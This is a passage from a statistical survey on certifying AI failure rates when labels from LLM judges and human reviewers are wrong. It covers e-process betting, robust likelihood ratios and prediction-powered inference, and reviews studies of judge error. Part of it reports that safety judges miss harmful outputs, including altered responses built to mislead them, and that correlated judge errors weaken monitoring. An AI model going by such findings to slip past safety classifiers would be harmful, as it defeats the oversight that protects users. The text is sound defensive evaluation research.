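| 0.1 | 2,998 | 104 | about 6,330 |

At a recorded failure rate of 0.5%, about one label in 200 is a failure. A bettor who stakes 0.99 needs 398 passes to recover from each failure, so she loses in the long run, even though the recorded rate is only half of the 1% she is betting against. A bettor who stakes 0.5 needs only 137 passes, so she gains in the long run. A stake of 0.1 also wins eventually, but it needs more labels than a stake of 0.5.

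The best bet depends on the failure rate, which nobody knows at the start. Bets may depend on earlier labels, so the evaluator can begin with a guess and adjust it. She can also divide the initial wealth between several bettors and follow their average, since an average of supermartingales is also a supermartingale. Splitting the wealth equally between bets of 0.99 and 0.5 raises the number of passes needed on a run without failures from 305 to 359, but a failure does not wipe out the half staked at 0.5. In *Certified Corruption Budgets*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) use the same method with 14 constant bets, from 1 down to 0.011, for leaderboards that rank AI models by users' votes. Larger bets lead to a verdict sooner, but they also let a single forged vote multiply the wealth by more.

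In the long run, suitable bets exclude any candidate value m that is more than ε away from q, while values within ε may never be excluded. The endpoints of a two-sided interval therefore approach q − ε and q + ε. Its width approaches 2ε, the smallest width possible under TV contamination, with no factor of 28. Wang and Ramdas don't prove a width theorem for this process and list a better understanding of it among the open problems, but it is still the most useful part of their paper for someone who evaluates failure rates.

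### Testing one failure rate against another

The games so far specify the failure rate that the bettor wants to reject, but not how she bets. If she also has a specific alternative in mind, she can use the likelihood ratio to choose her bets. Let P0 be the distribution of a label under the claim to be rejected, and P1 its distribution under the alternative. Each label multiplies her wealth by its probability under P1 divided by its probability under P0. The game is fair when the labels are clean and come from P0, and if P1 is true, no other strategy makes her wealth grow faster on average.

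It is also fragile. If the alternative P1 is a system that never fails, a failure has probability zero under P1, so a single false alarm reduces the wealth to zero. In 1965 Huber proposed truncating the ratio, replacing values above some c″ by c″ and values below some c′ by c′. His test achieves the best possible trade-off between the two kinds of error, but he did not say how to set the thresholds to keep the probability of a false rejection below a chosen α.

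Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, supply that step with the argument about the length of a range. The truncated ratio lies between c′ and c″, so contamination can raise its expected value under P0 by at most (c″ − c′)ε. They divide the truncated ratio by

its expected value under P0 + (c″ − c′)ε,

and the product of the resulting factors is a nonnegative supermartingale under every contamination of P0 that respects the per-step cap. By Ville's inequality, the evaluator can reject P0 as soon as the product reaches 1/α.

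Suppose she wants to reject a failure rate of 3%, believes the true rate to be 0.5%, and sets ε at 1%. Huber's equations for the two limits give c′ = 0.503 and c″ = 1.015, and the factors become:

| Label | Plain ratio | After truncation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1.0258 | 1.0152 | 1.0102 |
| Failure | 0.1667 | 0.5034 | 0.5009 |

The bettor now loses half of her wealth on each failure instead of five sixths, but she earns less than half as much on each pass. Without failures, she needs 296 passes. If 0.5% of the items are labeled as failures, she needs about 450 labels, compared with about 180 for the plain ratio, which treats every label as correct.

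The factors in the last column equal those of Wang and Ramdas's betting process for m = 3%, ε = 1% and a bet of 0.51. They match because, with only two possible labels, any pair of factors that makes the game fair at a recorded rate of 2% is a bet of some size. For pass-or-fail labels, the robust likelihood ratio therefore offers a way to choose the bet but no additional protection. It offers more when a record can take many values, such as a judge's score from 1 to 10.

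Saha and Ramdas require ε to be less than half the total variation distance between P0 and P1. For failure rates of 3% and 0.5%, that distance is 2.5 percentage points, so ε must be below 1.25%. At 1.25%, missed failures could lower a true rate of 3% to a recorded 1.75%, and false alarms could raise a true rate of 0.5% to the same recorded rate, so no test could distinguish the two.

Meeting the condition protects against false rejections, but it doesn't ensure that the test ever rejects. Suppose a system's true failure rate is 0.5% and the labeller's false alarms raise the recorded rate to 1.5%, which a cap of 1% allows. With the factors in the table, the wealth then shrinks by about 0.04% per label on average and most likely never reaches 20. Saha and Ramdas guarantee eventual rejection only for a sufficiently small ε, and 1% is too large here. At ε = 0.5%, their test rejects even with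 the worst false alarms the cap allows, after about 520 labels. At 1%, a smaller bet of about 0.26 would also lead to rejection, but it needs some 4,300 labels.

The condition can also be too strict for an evaluator who only wants a certificate. It requires that the test be able to succeed even when false alarms make a good system look bad, but she may be content to leave such a system uncertified. She can then use the betting process with a cap of 2%, well over the limit of 1.25%. If the recorded rate is 0.5%, she will still rule out a true rate of 3%, because missed failures within the cap could lower the recorded rate only from 3% to 1%.

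A certificate has to reject every failure rate of 3% or more, and the evaluator rarely knows the alternative in advance. Saha and Ramdas show that for pass-or-fail labels, and for many other one-parameter families, a test of the boundary value of 3% also covers all higher rates. In their method, the evaluator estimates an unknown alternative from earlier labels and uses the estimate for the next bet. A poor estimate slows the test but doesn't weaken its protection against false rejections. As ε goes to zero, the growth rate of wealth in the basic test of P0 against P1 approaches the best possible with clean labels, so allowing for a very small cap on contamination barely slows the test.

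### Anytime-valid audits of AI systems

Betting is also used to audit AI systems, though so far mostly without protection against contamination. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) considers an auditor who decides as she goes along which cases to examine and when to stop. She bets that the system performs below a threshold on some sizeable subgroup of cases, for example one that makes up at least 5% of the total. Her wealth is an e-process, the general term for evidence that obeys Ville's inequality, and when it reaches 1/α she has shown that the system has a weak spot. From a preset point onwards, a second e-process tests the opposite claim, that her search strategy has found a weak spot and will stay on it. In simulations with a severe weakness, an auditor who already knew where to look needed only 15 to 25 cases.

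This method assumes clean labels and does not distinguish a case's recorded score from its true one. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues audit a system that extracts social circumstances, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. They compare its answers with human annotations of 81 notes in 28 categories. The system and the annotators agree in 88% of the comparisons, but agreement in individual categories ranges from 58% to 100%. They count every disagreement as the system's mistake, though some may be the annotator's.

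One could add Wang and Ramdas's correction for wrong labels to this game, but the cap on the share of wrong labels would have to hold for the cases the auditor selects. She deliberately moves towards subgroups with low scores, as the adaptive auditor in the experiment did very effectively. If 1% of all labels are wrong and they all fall in one subgroup with 5% of the cases, then 20% of that subgroup's labels are wrong. Zhou and colleagues set their threshold at 83% accuracy. To show that such a subgroup's true accuracy is below 83%, the auditor would need a recorded accuracy below 63%. A cap that is harmless for the overall failure rate can therefore make a search for weak spots nearly useless, unless the auditor has reason to think that the wrong labels are spread evenly.

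Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, do allow for errors in the evaluation. They study systems that revise an answer repeatedly until an automatic verifier gives it a good enough score. Repeated revision gives a bad answer many chances to get a high score from an imperfect verifier, so releasing an answer because of one high score is unsafe. Cho and Sun instead collect a pool of answers that are known to be wrong but scored well. They compare each new score with this pool, convert its rank into a bet, and release the answer only when the wealth accumulated from these bets reaches 1/α. If the pool's scores are at least as high as those the system gets on tasks it cannot solve, the probability of releasing an answer to such a task is at most α.

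Their guarantee does not assume any limit on the verifier's errors, but it does depend on which answers an earlier round of labelling put in the pool. Adding a correct answer to the pool by mistake does little damage, because the answer probably has a high score and so makes release harder. The more harmful mistake is leaving out a wrong answer that the earlier labeller took for correct. If the answer was convincing enough to fool the labeller, it probably had the kind of high score that the pool was meant to contain.

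## Relying on a random subset of clean labels

An evaluator who can get trustworthy labels for a random subset of the outputs needs neither a cap on the judge's errors nor a model of them. If experts carefully review a random 300 of the 3,000 outputs with no observed failure and also find no failures, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.99%. This is lower than the 1.10% that a 1% cap gave with all 3,000 labels. The 0.99% bound would hold even if the original labeller had missed every failure in the record.

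This bound ignores the other 2,700 labels. They add no information when all of them are passes, but if the judge flags some outputs, its labels may provide useful information about the rest. Prediction-powered inference can use that information without assuming the judge's labels are correct.

### Correcting the judge's average

Write J for the judge's label on an output and Y for the clean label, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The judge labels all N outputs, and reviewers label n of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate the failure rate as

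(average of J over all N outputs) + (average of Y − J over the n reviewed outputs).

The difference Y − J is 1 for a missed failure, −1 for a false alarm and 0 when the two labels agree. Its expected value is therefore m − f, the share of missed failures minus the share of false alarms. Since θ = q + m − f, the judge's labels give an estimate of q and the review gives an estimate of m − f. Suppose a judge flags 2% of outputs, with missed failures on 0.5% and false alarms on 1.5%. The correction is then −1 percentage point on average, so the estimate averages 1%, the true rate. Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

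The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, where the standard error is

√(variance of (Y − J)/n + variance of J/N).

N is normally much larger than n, so the interval's width depends mainly on how often the judge is wrong. An accurate judge can greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human labels with an image classifier and 449 without it. When they treated the predictions as true labels, the interval missed the true value in every one of their applications.

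The guarantee holds because the reviewed outputs are chosen at random. An output has the same chance of review whether the judge got it right or wrong, so the judge's errors are as common among the reviewed outputs as elsewhere, apart from sampling error. This is true even if the errors depend on the true label or all fall on sarcastic comments. An evaluator who reviewed only the outputs flagged by the judge above would find that three flags in four are false alarms, but she would never see a missed failure. Her corrected failure rate would be 0.5%, half the true rate, however many flags she checked.

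Two further conditions are easy to break. The evaluator has to finalize the judge before the review. If she adjusts its prompt until it agrees with the 300 clean labels, the correction computed from those labels will understate its errors on the other outputs. The reviewed outputs must also come from the distribution that the claim is about. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to reweight the clean labels if the mix of inputs has changed in a known way. They also handle a change in how common each class is, using labelled images from 2013 to count plankton in images from 2014. But that correction, much like Rogan and Gladen's, inverts the judge's error rates, and it assumes that those rates are the same in both years. An evaluator who has only old clean labels therefore has to assume that the judge's error rates have not changed.

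### When failures are rare

Suppose that θ is 1%, reviewers label 300 outputs, and the judge disagrees with the truth on 2% of outputs. Assume too that the judge has labelled so many outputs that its own average has almost no sampling error. The reviewers can expect to find three failures and six disagreements with the judge. The standard deviation of a count of rare events is about the square root of its expected value, so the standard errors are

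- for the clean labels alone, √3/300, or about 0.57%;
- for the correction, √6/300, or about 0.82%.

Using the judge makes the estimate worse, even though the judge is right 98% of the time. The evaluator would need about twice as many clean labels to match the precision she had without it.

A judge that passes everything is wrong on 1% of these outputs. Because J is always 0, the correction is just the average of the clean labels, which is the estimate we would get without a judge. Roughly, then, an unweighted judge helps only if it is wrong less often than the system fails. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it would need an accuracy above 99.9%.

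Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the judge a weight λ. Their estimate is

(average of Y over the reviewed outputs) + λ × (average of J over all outputs − average of J over the reviewed outputs).

With λ = 0 it ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 it is the original estimator. The expected value is θ for any fixed λ, so a poor choice costs precision but introduces no bias. The best weight is

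λ* = Cov(Y, J) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(J)).

For pass-or-fail labels with N much larger than n, this weight equals the share of true failures among flagged outputs minus the share among unflagged outputs. If a quarter of flagged outputs are true failures, each flag should count as about a quarter of a failure. The table compares three judges that all disagree with the truth on 2% of outputs. Without weighting, each gives a standard error of 0.81% or 0.82%.

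| Failures that the judge catches | Flags that are right | Best weight | Standard error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | about 0 | 0.57% |
| Half | 25% | 0.24 | 0.54% |
| All | 33% | 0.33 | 0.47% |

With the best weight, the judge does no harm but doesn't help much. Adding the judge in the middle row makes 300 clean labels as informative as about 340 without a judge, and adding the one that catches every failure makes them as informative as about 445. When failures are rare, the share of the variance that a judge removes is roughly the share of failures it catches times the share of its flags that are right. That product has to reach 50% to halve the number of clean labels needed, as it does for a judge that catches about 71% of failures and is right in about 71% of its flags.

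A bigger worry is that the standard intervals in both papers rely on a normal approximation, which is accurate only in large samples, and three expected failures are far too few. If the judge that catches 40% of failures and raises no false alarms is used on a system with a failure rate of 0.2%, only 0.12% of outputs are missed failures, so there is a 70% chance that a random 300 contain none. When that happens, the judge and the reviewers agree on all 300, and the estimated correction and its estimated variance are both zero. With 300,000 judged outputs, the unweighted interval is then a narrow one around 0.08%. The evaluator therefore issues a false certificate at 0.1% with a probability of a little under 70%, which is lower than the 98% without any review but far above 5%. Estimating λ from the same 300 labels doesn't help, because a sample without failures gives an estimated weight of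 zero and an interval from 0 to 0.

An exact method avoids this. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any valid interval for the judge's average and any valid interval for the correction combine into a valid interval for θ if their error probabilities add up to at most α. If 300 reviewed outputs contain no missed failures, a Clopper–Pearson bound on the rate of missed failures is still about 1% or more, and so is the resulting bound on θ. Random clean labels protect the evaluator from the judge's errors only if she also uses an interval suited to rare events. Feng and colleagues also start from the weighted estimator, and set up a one-sided prediction-powered test of θ against θ0 alongside their own test, which uses estimates of the judge's TPR and FPR.

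Evaluators who want a more precise estimate from few labels sometimes make assumptions about the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* restricts the judge's TPR and FPR to ranges that the clean labels make plausible, accepting some bias in exchange for less variance. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of competing methods, or up to about 30% lower when the judge was modelled separately at different levels of confidence. This trade is reasonable for comparing systems but less attractive for a certificate, because the bias could make an unsafe system look safe.

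### Choosing which outputs to review

A uniform lottery spends most of its clean labels on outputs that are almost certainly fine. The evaluator may give some outputs a better chance of review, provided that every output has some chance, that she knows what it was, and that she divides by it afterwards. If L is 1 for a reviewed output and 0 otherwise, and π is its probability of review, each output contributes

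J + (L/π)(Y − J).

If an output has a 10% chance of review, an error in it counts ten times when reviewers check the output and zero times when they don't, so it counts once on average.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, use the classical result that the best review probability π is proportional to the standard deviation of the clean label given everything known before the review. Suppose an evaluator has 3,000 outputs, an average of 300 reviews, and the judge from the middle row of the table. A flagged output has a 25% probability of being a failure, so its clean label has a standard deviation of 0.43. For an unflagged output, the probability is 0.5% and the standard deviation is 0.07. The evaluator should therefore review about 55% of the flagged outputs and 9% of the others. This lowers the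 standard error from 0.54% to 0.46%. Without the judge, she would need about 470 random clean labels to reach the same standard error.

For an evaluator who wants to stop as soon as she has enough clean labels, Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, turn the weighted labels into a betting game. In the notation used here, the wealth of a bettor who doubts that the failure rate is as high as θ0 changes with each output by the factor

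1 + b(θ0 − J − (L/π)(Y − J)).

The term after θ0 has expected value −θ however inaccurate the judge is, so Ville's inequality applies as before. Inaccurate predictions slow the growth of the bettor's wealth but don't raise the chance of a false rejection. Review probabilities and bets may depend on everything seen so far.

The bets have to be small, though, because a single missed failure may count 1/π_min times if π can be as low as π_min. To keep the wealth from going negative, b must not exceed 1/(1/π_min − θ0). With a 10% chance of review for every output, the largest bet against a failure rate of 1% is about 0.1 instead of about 1. If neither the judge nor the reviewers find a failure, the wealth reaches 20 after 2,995 outputs, of which reviewers have seen about 300. An evaluator without a judge needs 299 clean labels to reach the same conclusion. Lowering the chance of review to 1%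 multiplies the number of outputs by ten and leaves the number of reviews at about 300.

Xu and colleagues designed their game for a slightly different task, choosing a setting for a deployed system while labels come in. In one example, a safety classifier scores a language model's answers and replaces the risky ones with a default response. The operator wants the least restrictive cutoff that keeps the rate of harmful answers under a limit. She also wants all the cutoffs she uses along the way to be safe, with probability 1 − α for the whole sequence. In their experiments, on simulated data and on the ImageNet collection of photographs, they set the limit at 10%, α at 5% and the labelling budget at 30% of the items. Concentrating the labels where the model was uncertain led to better settings for the same number of labels than labelling everything or picking 30% at random. Under every policy,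 fewer than 5% of runs had an unsafe setting at any point.

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, extend the idea to almost any test that works by betting. (An e-value is a measure of evidence like the bettor's wealth.) Suppose that a test multiplies the wealth by e(Y) when the label is Y. They replace this factor by

e(J) + (L/π)(e(Y) − e(J)),

which has the same expected value. It stays nonnegative if π is at least 1 − a/c, where a and c are the smallest and largest values that e can take. In the game for failure rates, both the factor and the condition reduce to those of Xu and colleagues. The general version also covers tasks such as detecting the moment when a deployed model starts to fail more often, and the evaluator may retrain the judge on past clean labels as she goes.

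Csillag and colleagues report that their method often cuts the cost of collecting data by a factor of 100 to 1,000. An evaluator whose judge flags nothing should not expect savings close to that. In this game, rarer reviews force smaller bets, so ruling out a failure rate of θ0 still takes about 3/θ0 clean labels. For a failure rate of 0.1%, that is about 3,000 labels.

Gao and colleagues provide the clearest application to language models so far. Three language models judge every item, and a human may then label it, with a probability that depends on the judges' outputs and on earlier human labels. Every item is equally likely to be selected for human labelling until there are at least 30 human labels. After that, the procedure gives higher probability to items whose human labels are expected to be hard to predict. The method does not assume that the judges are accurate, calibrated or independent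 of one another. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two models, it needed about 870 human labels on average to reach a confidence sequence of width 0.10, compared with about 1,100 for the strongest competing method.

That is a reduction of 21%, but the target interval is wide. An ordinary 95% interval of the same width takes at most 385 human labels and no judge, if the evaluator checks the results only once. Much of the 870 is probably needed to let the evaluator stop at any time. An interval ten percentage points wide is enough to compare two chatbots but too wide to certify a failure rate below 1%.

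### When the clean labels are wrong

The main objection to this approach is that reviewers make mistakes too. Gao and colleagues define their target as the mean of the human labels. This is reasonable for Chatbot Arena, because people's choices settle which answer they prefer. But a reviewer can be wrong about whether an output contains working instructions for a weapon. Defining failure as whatever the reviewer says removes this error only by changing what θ means.

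Let H be the label that the reviewer records and h the probability that it is "failure". Putting H in place of Y in the estimator gives an expected value of

q + (h − q) = h.

The judge's errors still cancel, but the reviewer's do not, so a prediction-powered interval covers h whatever the judge does. If each reviewer label has at most a probability ε of being wrong, θ lies within ε of h, and an upper bound U on h becomes an upper bound U + ε on θ. This is the same widening as with a single set of labels, and it brings back the width floor. In the betting games the charge is again εb per round, because a reviewer's label enters with weight 1/π but only with probability π.

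When the judge and the reviewer both miss a failure, their labels agree, so the failure adds nothing to the correction. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that either is right, especially if the reviewer sees the judge's verdict first.

In the clean run, the 300 expert reviews gave a bound of 0.99%. If up to 1% of the experts' labels may be wrong, the bound rises to 1.99%, compared with 1.10% from the 3,000 original labels under the same cap. The expert reviews give a tighter bound than the original labels only if the experts' error rate is below about 0.11%, roughly a tenth of the cap on the original labeller. With 600 reviews and no failures, it only has to be below about 0.60%. A random clean subset therefore improves on capping the original labeller's error rate only if its labels are enough cleaner. The evaluator again needs a value for ε, this time for the reviewers, which she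 could try to get by having others audit them.

Choosing the outputs actively can make the reviewers' errors more costly. The bound U + ε assumes that ε caps the probability of an error on every output, if someone were to review it. An evaluator may know only that at most a share ε of the labels she actually collected is wrong. Those errors could all fall on the outputs with the lowest chance of review, where each label counts most, and shift the estimate by up to

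ε × (average chance of review) / (lowest chance of review).

If every output is equally likely to be labelled, wrong labels could hide a failure rate of up to ε, the fraction of labels that are wrong. If the average chance of being labelled is 10% and the lowest is 2%, the limit rises to 5ε, so three wrong labels among 300 could hide a failure rate of 5%. A labelling policy mostly skips outputs that are predicted to be safe, and a reviewer who also expects them to be safe is more likely to miss a failure among them.

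## What label errors in evaluations look like

Label errors are hard to handle because they can be common, depend on the true label, and vary in frequency from one setting to another. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a 1% cap on errors is safe, or that a judge's TPR and FPR will carry over from one evaluation to the next. Studies from 2025 and 2026 compare judges with people, judges with other judges, and people with each other. Most deliberately include many failures or hard cases, so an evaluator can't copy their error shares into a bound for a system that rarely fails.

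### How often judges are wrong

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, collected 41,944 answers from seven open-weight models. Their judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, flagged 3.66% of them as harmful. Two people then labelled 1,050 of the answers, 150 from each model. The published totals and agreement rates determine how many errors of each kind the judge made by either person's standard:

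| Standard | True failures | Missed failures | True passes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 161 | 23 (14%) | 889 | 25 (2.8%) |
| Second annotator | 103 | 9 (9%) | 947 | 69 (7.3%) |

The judge flagged 163 of the 1,050 audited answers (15.5%), more than four times its rate in the full collection, so they can't be a plain random sample. This makes it hard to generalize from the audit to the rest. If the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in the full collection, Rogan and Gladen's correction gives a failure rate of 1.0% by the first annotator's standard and an impossible negative rate by the second's. If the shares of wrong labels among the judge's flags and among its passes are the same, the failure rates are 5.6% and 3.1%, respectively. The second calculation is right if Mishra and colleagues chose answers by the judge's verdict, but possibly neither is right if they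 chose them another way. Under either calculation, about 3% of the judge's labels in the full collection are wrong by the first annotator's standard, so a 1% cap on the share of wrong labels would be too low.

The evidence is more encouraging for missed failures, which are the only errors that a certificate has to cap. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three annotators each checked 76 responses that a judge had passed and 76 that it had flagged. They found one, zero and three failures among the passes, but judged that seven, five and fifteen of the flagged responses were not failures. This supports a small cap on missed failures, but with only 76 passes checked, even finding no failures is compatible with a failure rate of 3.9% among the judge's passes.

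In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked a judge on 270 responses, and the judge matched the human label on 234. It missed 26 violations, which is 9.6% of all 270 responses. The paper reports this figure as the false negative rate and concludes that the judge misses one violation in ten. But the judge's published precision implies that about 195 of the responses were violations, so it missed about 13% of them. The published false alarm rate of 3.7% is also a share of all 270 responses, and the rate among true passes is about 13%. Since 13% of the labels were wrong, ε can't be small for this sample, though nearly three quarters of its responses were violations.

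Even the lowest of these FPRs, 2.8%, would produce about 84 flags among 3,000 outputs from a system that never fails. The labeller in the running example flagged none, so that labeller must differ from these judges, and the judges' missed-failure rates may not apply either.

### Error rates that change with the material

Correcting for a judge's errors requires TPR and FPR to stay the same between calibration and use. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested this for four open safety judges on 100 model responses, half of them harmful according to a majority of three annotators. They had a language model rewrite every response in three styles while keeping its content. New human labels agreed with the original ones in at least 99% of cases, but the judges' missed-failure rates changed:

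| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Each of the 50 harmful responses accounts for two percentage points, so WildGuard went from one missed failure to six. Llama Guard's missed-failure rate was stable, although its false-alarm rate rose from 12% to 18% on stories. For the other three judges, a TPR measured on ordinary text would be wrong for stories. When Eiras and colleagues altered the responses to mislead the judges, the highest missed-failure rates in their main comparison were 24%, 90%, 28% and 100%, in the order of the table.

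Changes in the false positive rate can distort a correction even more when failures are rare. The HarmBench classifier's false positive rate fell from 22% on the original responses to 14% on stories. Suppose an evaluator calibrates the classifier on the originals, then uses it on a system that writes stories and fails on 1% of outputs. The classifier would flag about 14.5% of outputs, fewer than the 22% she would expect if none were failures, so her corrected failure rate would be negative.

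A judge's accuracy also depends on the system under test and how it is prompted. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) covers four target models, 100 harmful requests and five ways of making them, from plain requests to automated attacks. People labelled 6,642 outputs that one judge had flagged and found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs. Another test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, so guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Accuracy also varied with the attack and the category of harm. Moving a judge's threshold would not have helped much. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probability that another judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on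 the attack.

These results show that error rates vary across targets and attacks, but the screening makes judges look worse than they would on all outputs. It removed nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. It also removed every failure that the first judge had missed, so the study can't show how often judges miss failures overall.

The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the recorded failure rate. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, label six models' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench under twelve wordings of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's recorded failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Zhang collected no human labels, so we don't know which wording was closest to the truth. But the true rate is the same under every wording,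 and under a cap it must lie within ε of each recorded rate. At least one wording therefore needs an ε of about 12%, half the gap between the lowest and highest rates. For GPT-4.1, whose recorded rate ranged from 3.2% to 5.2%, the same calculation gives only about 1%.

Zhang's figures also suggest that TPR and FPR vary across target models. Under one wording, GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 both had a recorded failure rate of 3.9%. If each wording had the same error rates for both models, their true failure rates would be about equal and a second wording should also give them similar results, but it gave 4.5% and 11.6%. Chance could explain part of this gap but probably not all of it.

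The effect of wording depended on the kind of harm. Recorded failure rates varied by 39.6 points for copyright, 4.3 points for chemical and biological harm, and not at all for harassment. The harassment result doesn't show that ε is tiny, because all twelve wordings produced zero recorded failures, and a judge that missed every failure would give the same result.

An evaluator can't always correct a judge's labels by explaining her standard to it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety differed from their built-in one. Such a judge's errors will fall on the items where its standard disagrees with the evaluator's, so they depend on the true labels. Huber contamination excludes errors of this kind, while TV contamination allows them.

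### Judges that err on the same items

Using several judges is a weaker check when they tend to make the same mistakes, because they are more likely to all miss the same failure. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models often make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

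Their measure doesn't transfer directly to pass-or-fail labels, because two judges that are both wrong about such a label always agree. What matters then is how often they are wrong on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 items, where the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The truth was the majority view of 100 annotators. Kohli converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, into a number of effective votes:

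effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391 this gives 2.18, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could raise it above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. They gave a unanimous answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong.

There is some evidence of shared errors in safety evaluations as well as in language inference and multiple choice. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three of the judges were right on 51% to 59% of outputs overall, but on only 17% to 30% of those that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, these accuracies would be the same. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that a bank of ten open-weight judges was equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the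 model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used product data from online shops, reports an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so changing the family helps somewhat more than changing the prompt.

Judges can share errors and still disagree often. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the items in BeaverTails, a collection of safety data. If two judges conflict on 10% of the items, at least one of them is wrong on 5% or more, so they cannot both have error rates of 1% or less.

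Errors shared between judges contradict the assumption that judges are independent of each other, but not the separate assumption that items are independent. If the outputs are independent, a judge that labels each one separately with fixed settings gives independent labels, even if it misses every failure on one topic. But when many items come from one template and the judge tends to miss failures on that template, its errors cluster, which makes a bound that assumes independent items less reliable.

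### Disagreement between people

The two annotators in the study by Mishra and colleagues disagreed on 78 of the 1,050 answers. One of them must be wrong each time, so at least one annotator made 39 or more errors, or 3.7%. The first annotator alone flagged 68 of the disputed answers, and the second alone flagged 10. Careless slips would probably be split more evenly, which suggests that the two applied different standards. Collecting more labels from either annotator would give a more precise estimate of the failure rate by that annotator's standard.

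Agreement is lower on borderline cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) on 225 prompts. The researchers had chosen prompts that a strong safety classifier had misclassified. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 responses, deliberately including many on which automatic judges disagreed. After resolving their differences, the raters classed 108 as neither safe nor harmful. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched their label 103 times and Llama Guard 102 times.

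Neither study gives an error rate for ordinary outputs, but both indicate where errors are likely. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), on safety in Southeast Asian languages and cultures, reports that annotators agreed less about responses, which failure rates usually describe, than about prompts. They agreed least about a middle category called "sensitive".

This matters most for methods that treat human labels as clean. In the running example, under a 1% cap, 300 expert reviews improved on the original labels only if the experts' error rate was below about 0.11%. None of these studies shows accuracy close to that. Experts may reach it when a system produces only clear refusals, since people seldom disagree about those, but they probably won't when it gives partial or hedged answers.

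### Two cases from capability evaluation

In capability evaluations, which measure what a system can do, a failure is a task the system didn't solve. The labels often come from automatic tests, which can look more objective than judgments of harm. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems, each reviewed by three experts to remove faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), mostly tests that rejected correct solutions.

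The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found difficult. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, but OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems outside that group. The 16.4% is also not a value for ε, because a test that rejects correct solutions mislabels an attempt only if the attempt is correct. Selecting difficult problems also favoured false alarms, because tests that accept wrong solutions would make a problem look easy and therefore unlikely to be among the 138.

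OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark the company had recommended. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Software agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of these to be broken, while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. If the 445 tasks that the filter passed are all sound, these counts mean that 27.4% or 34.1% of the public tasks are broken. Some tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, and others had tests that passed incomplete ones. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common choice of main problem was tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The agents chose this problem for 4.1%.

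Both audits make a small ε hard to defend without checking the tests, and the first also casts doubt on labels that experts have already reviewed. If an evaluator counts repeated attempts as separate items, the audits are also evidence against independent label errors, because a test that rejects one correct solution for using the wrong function name will reject every later solution that does the same.

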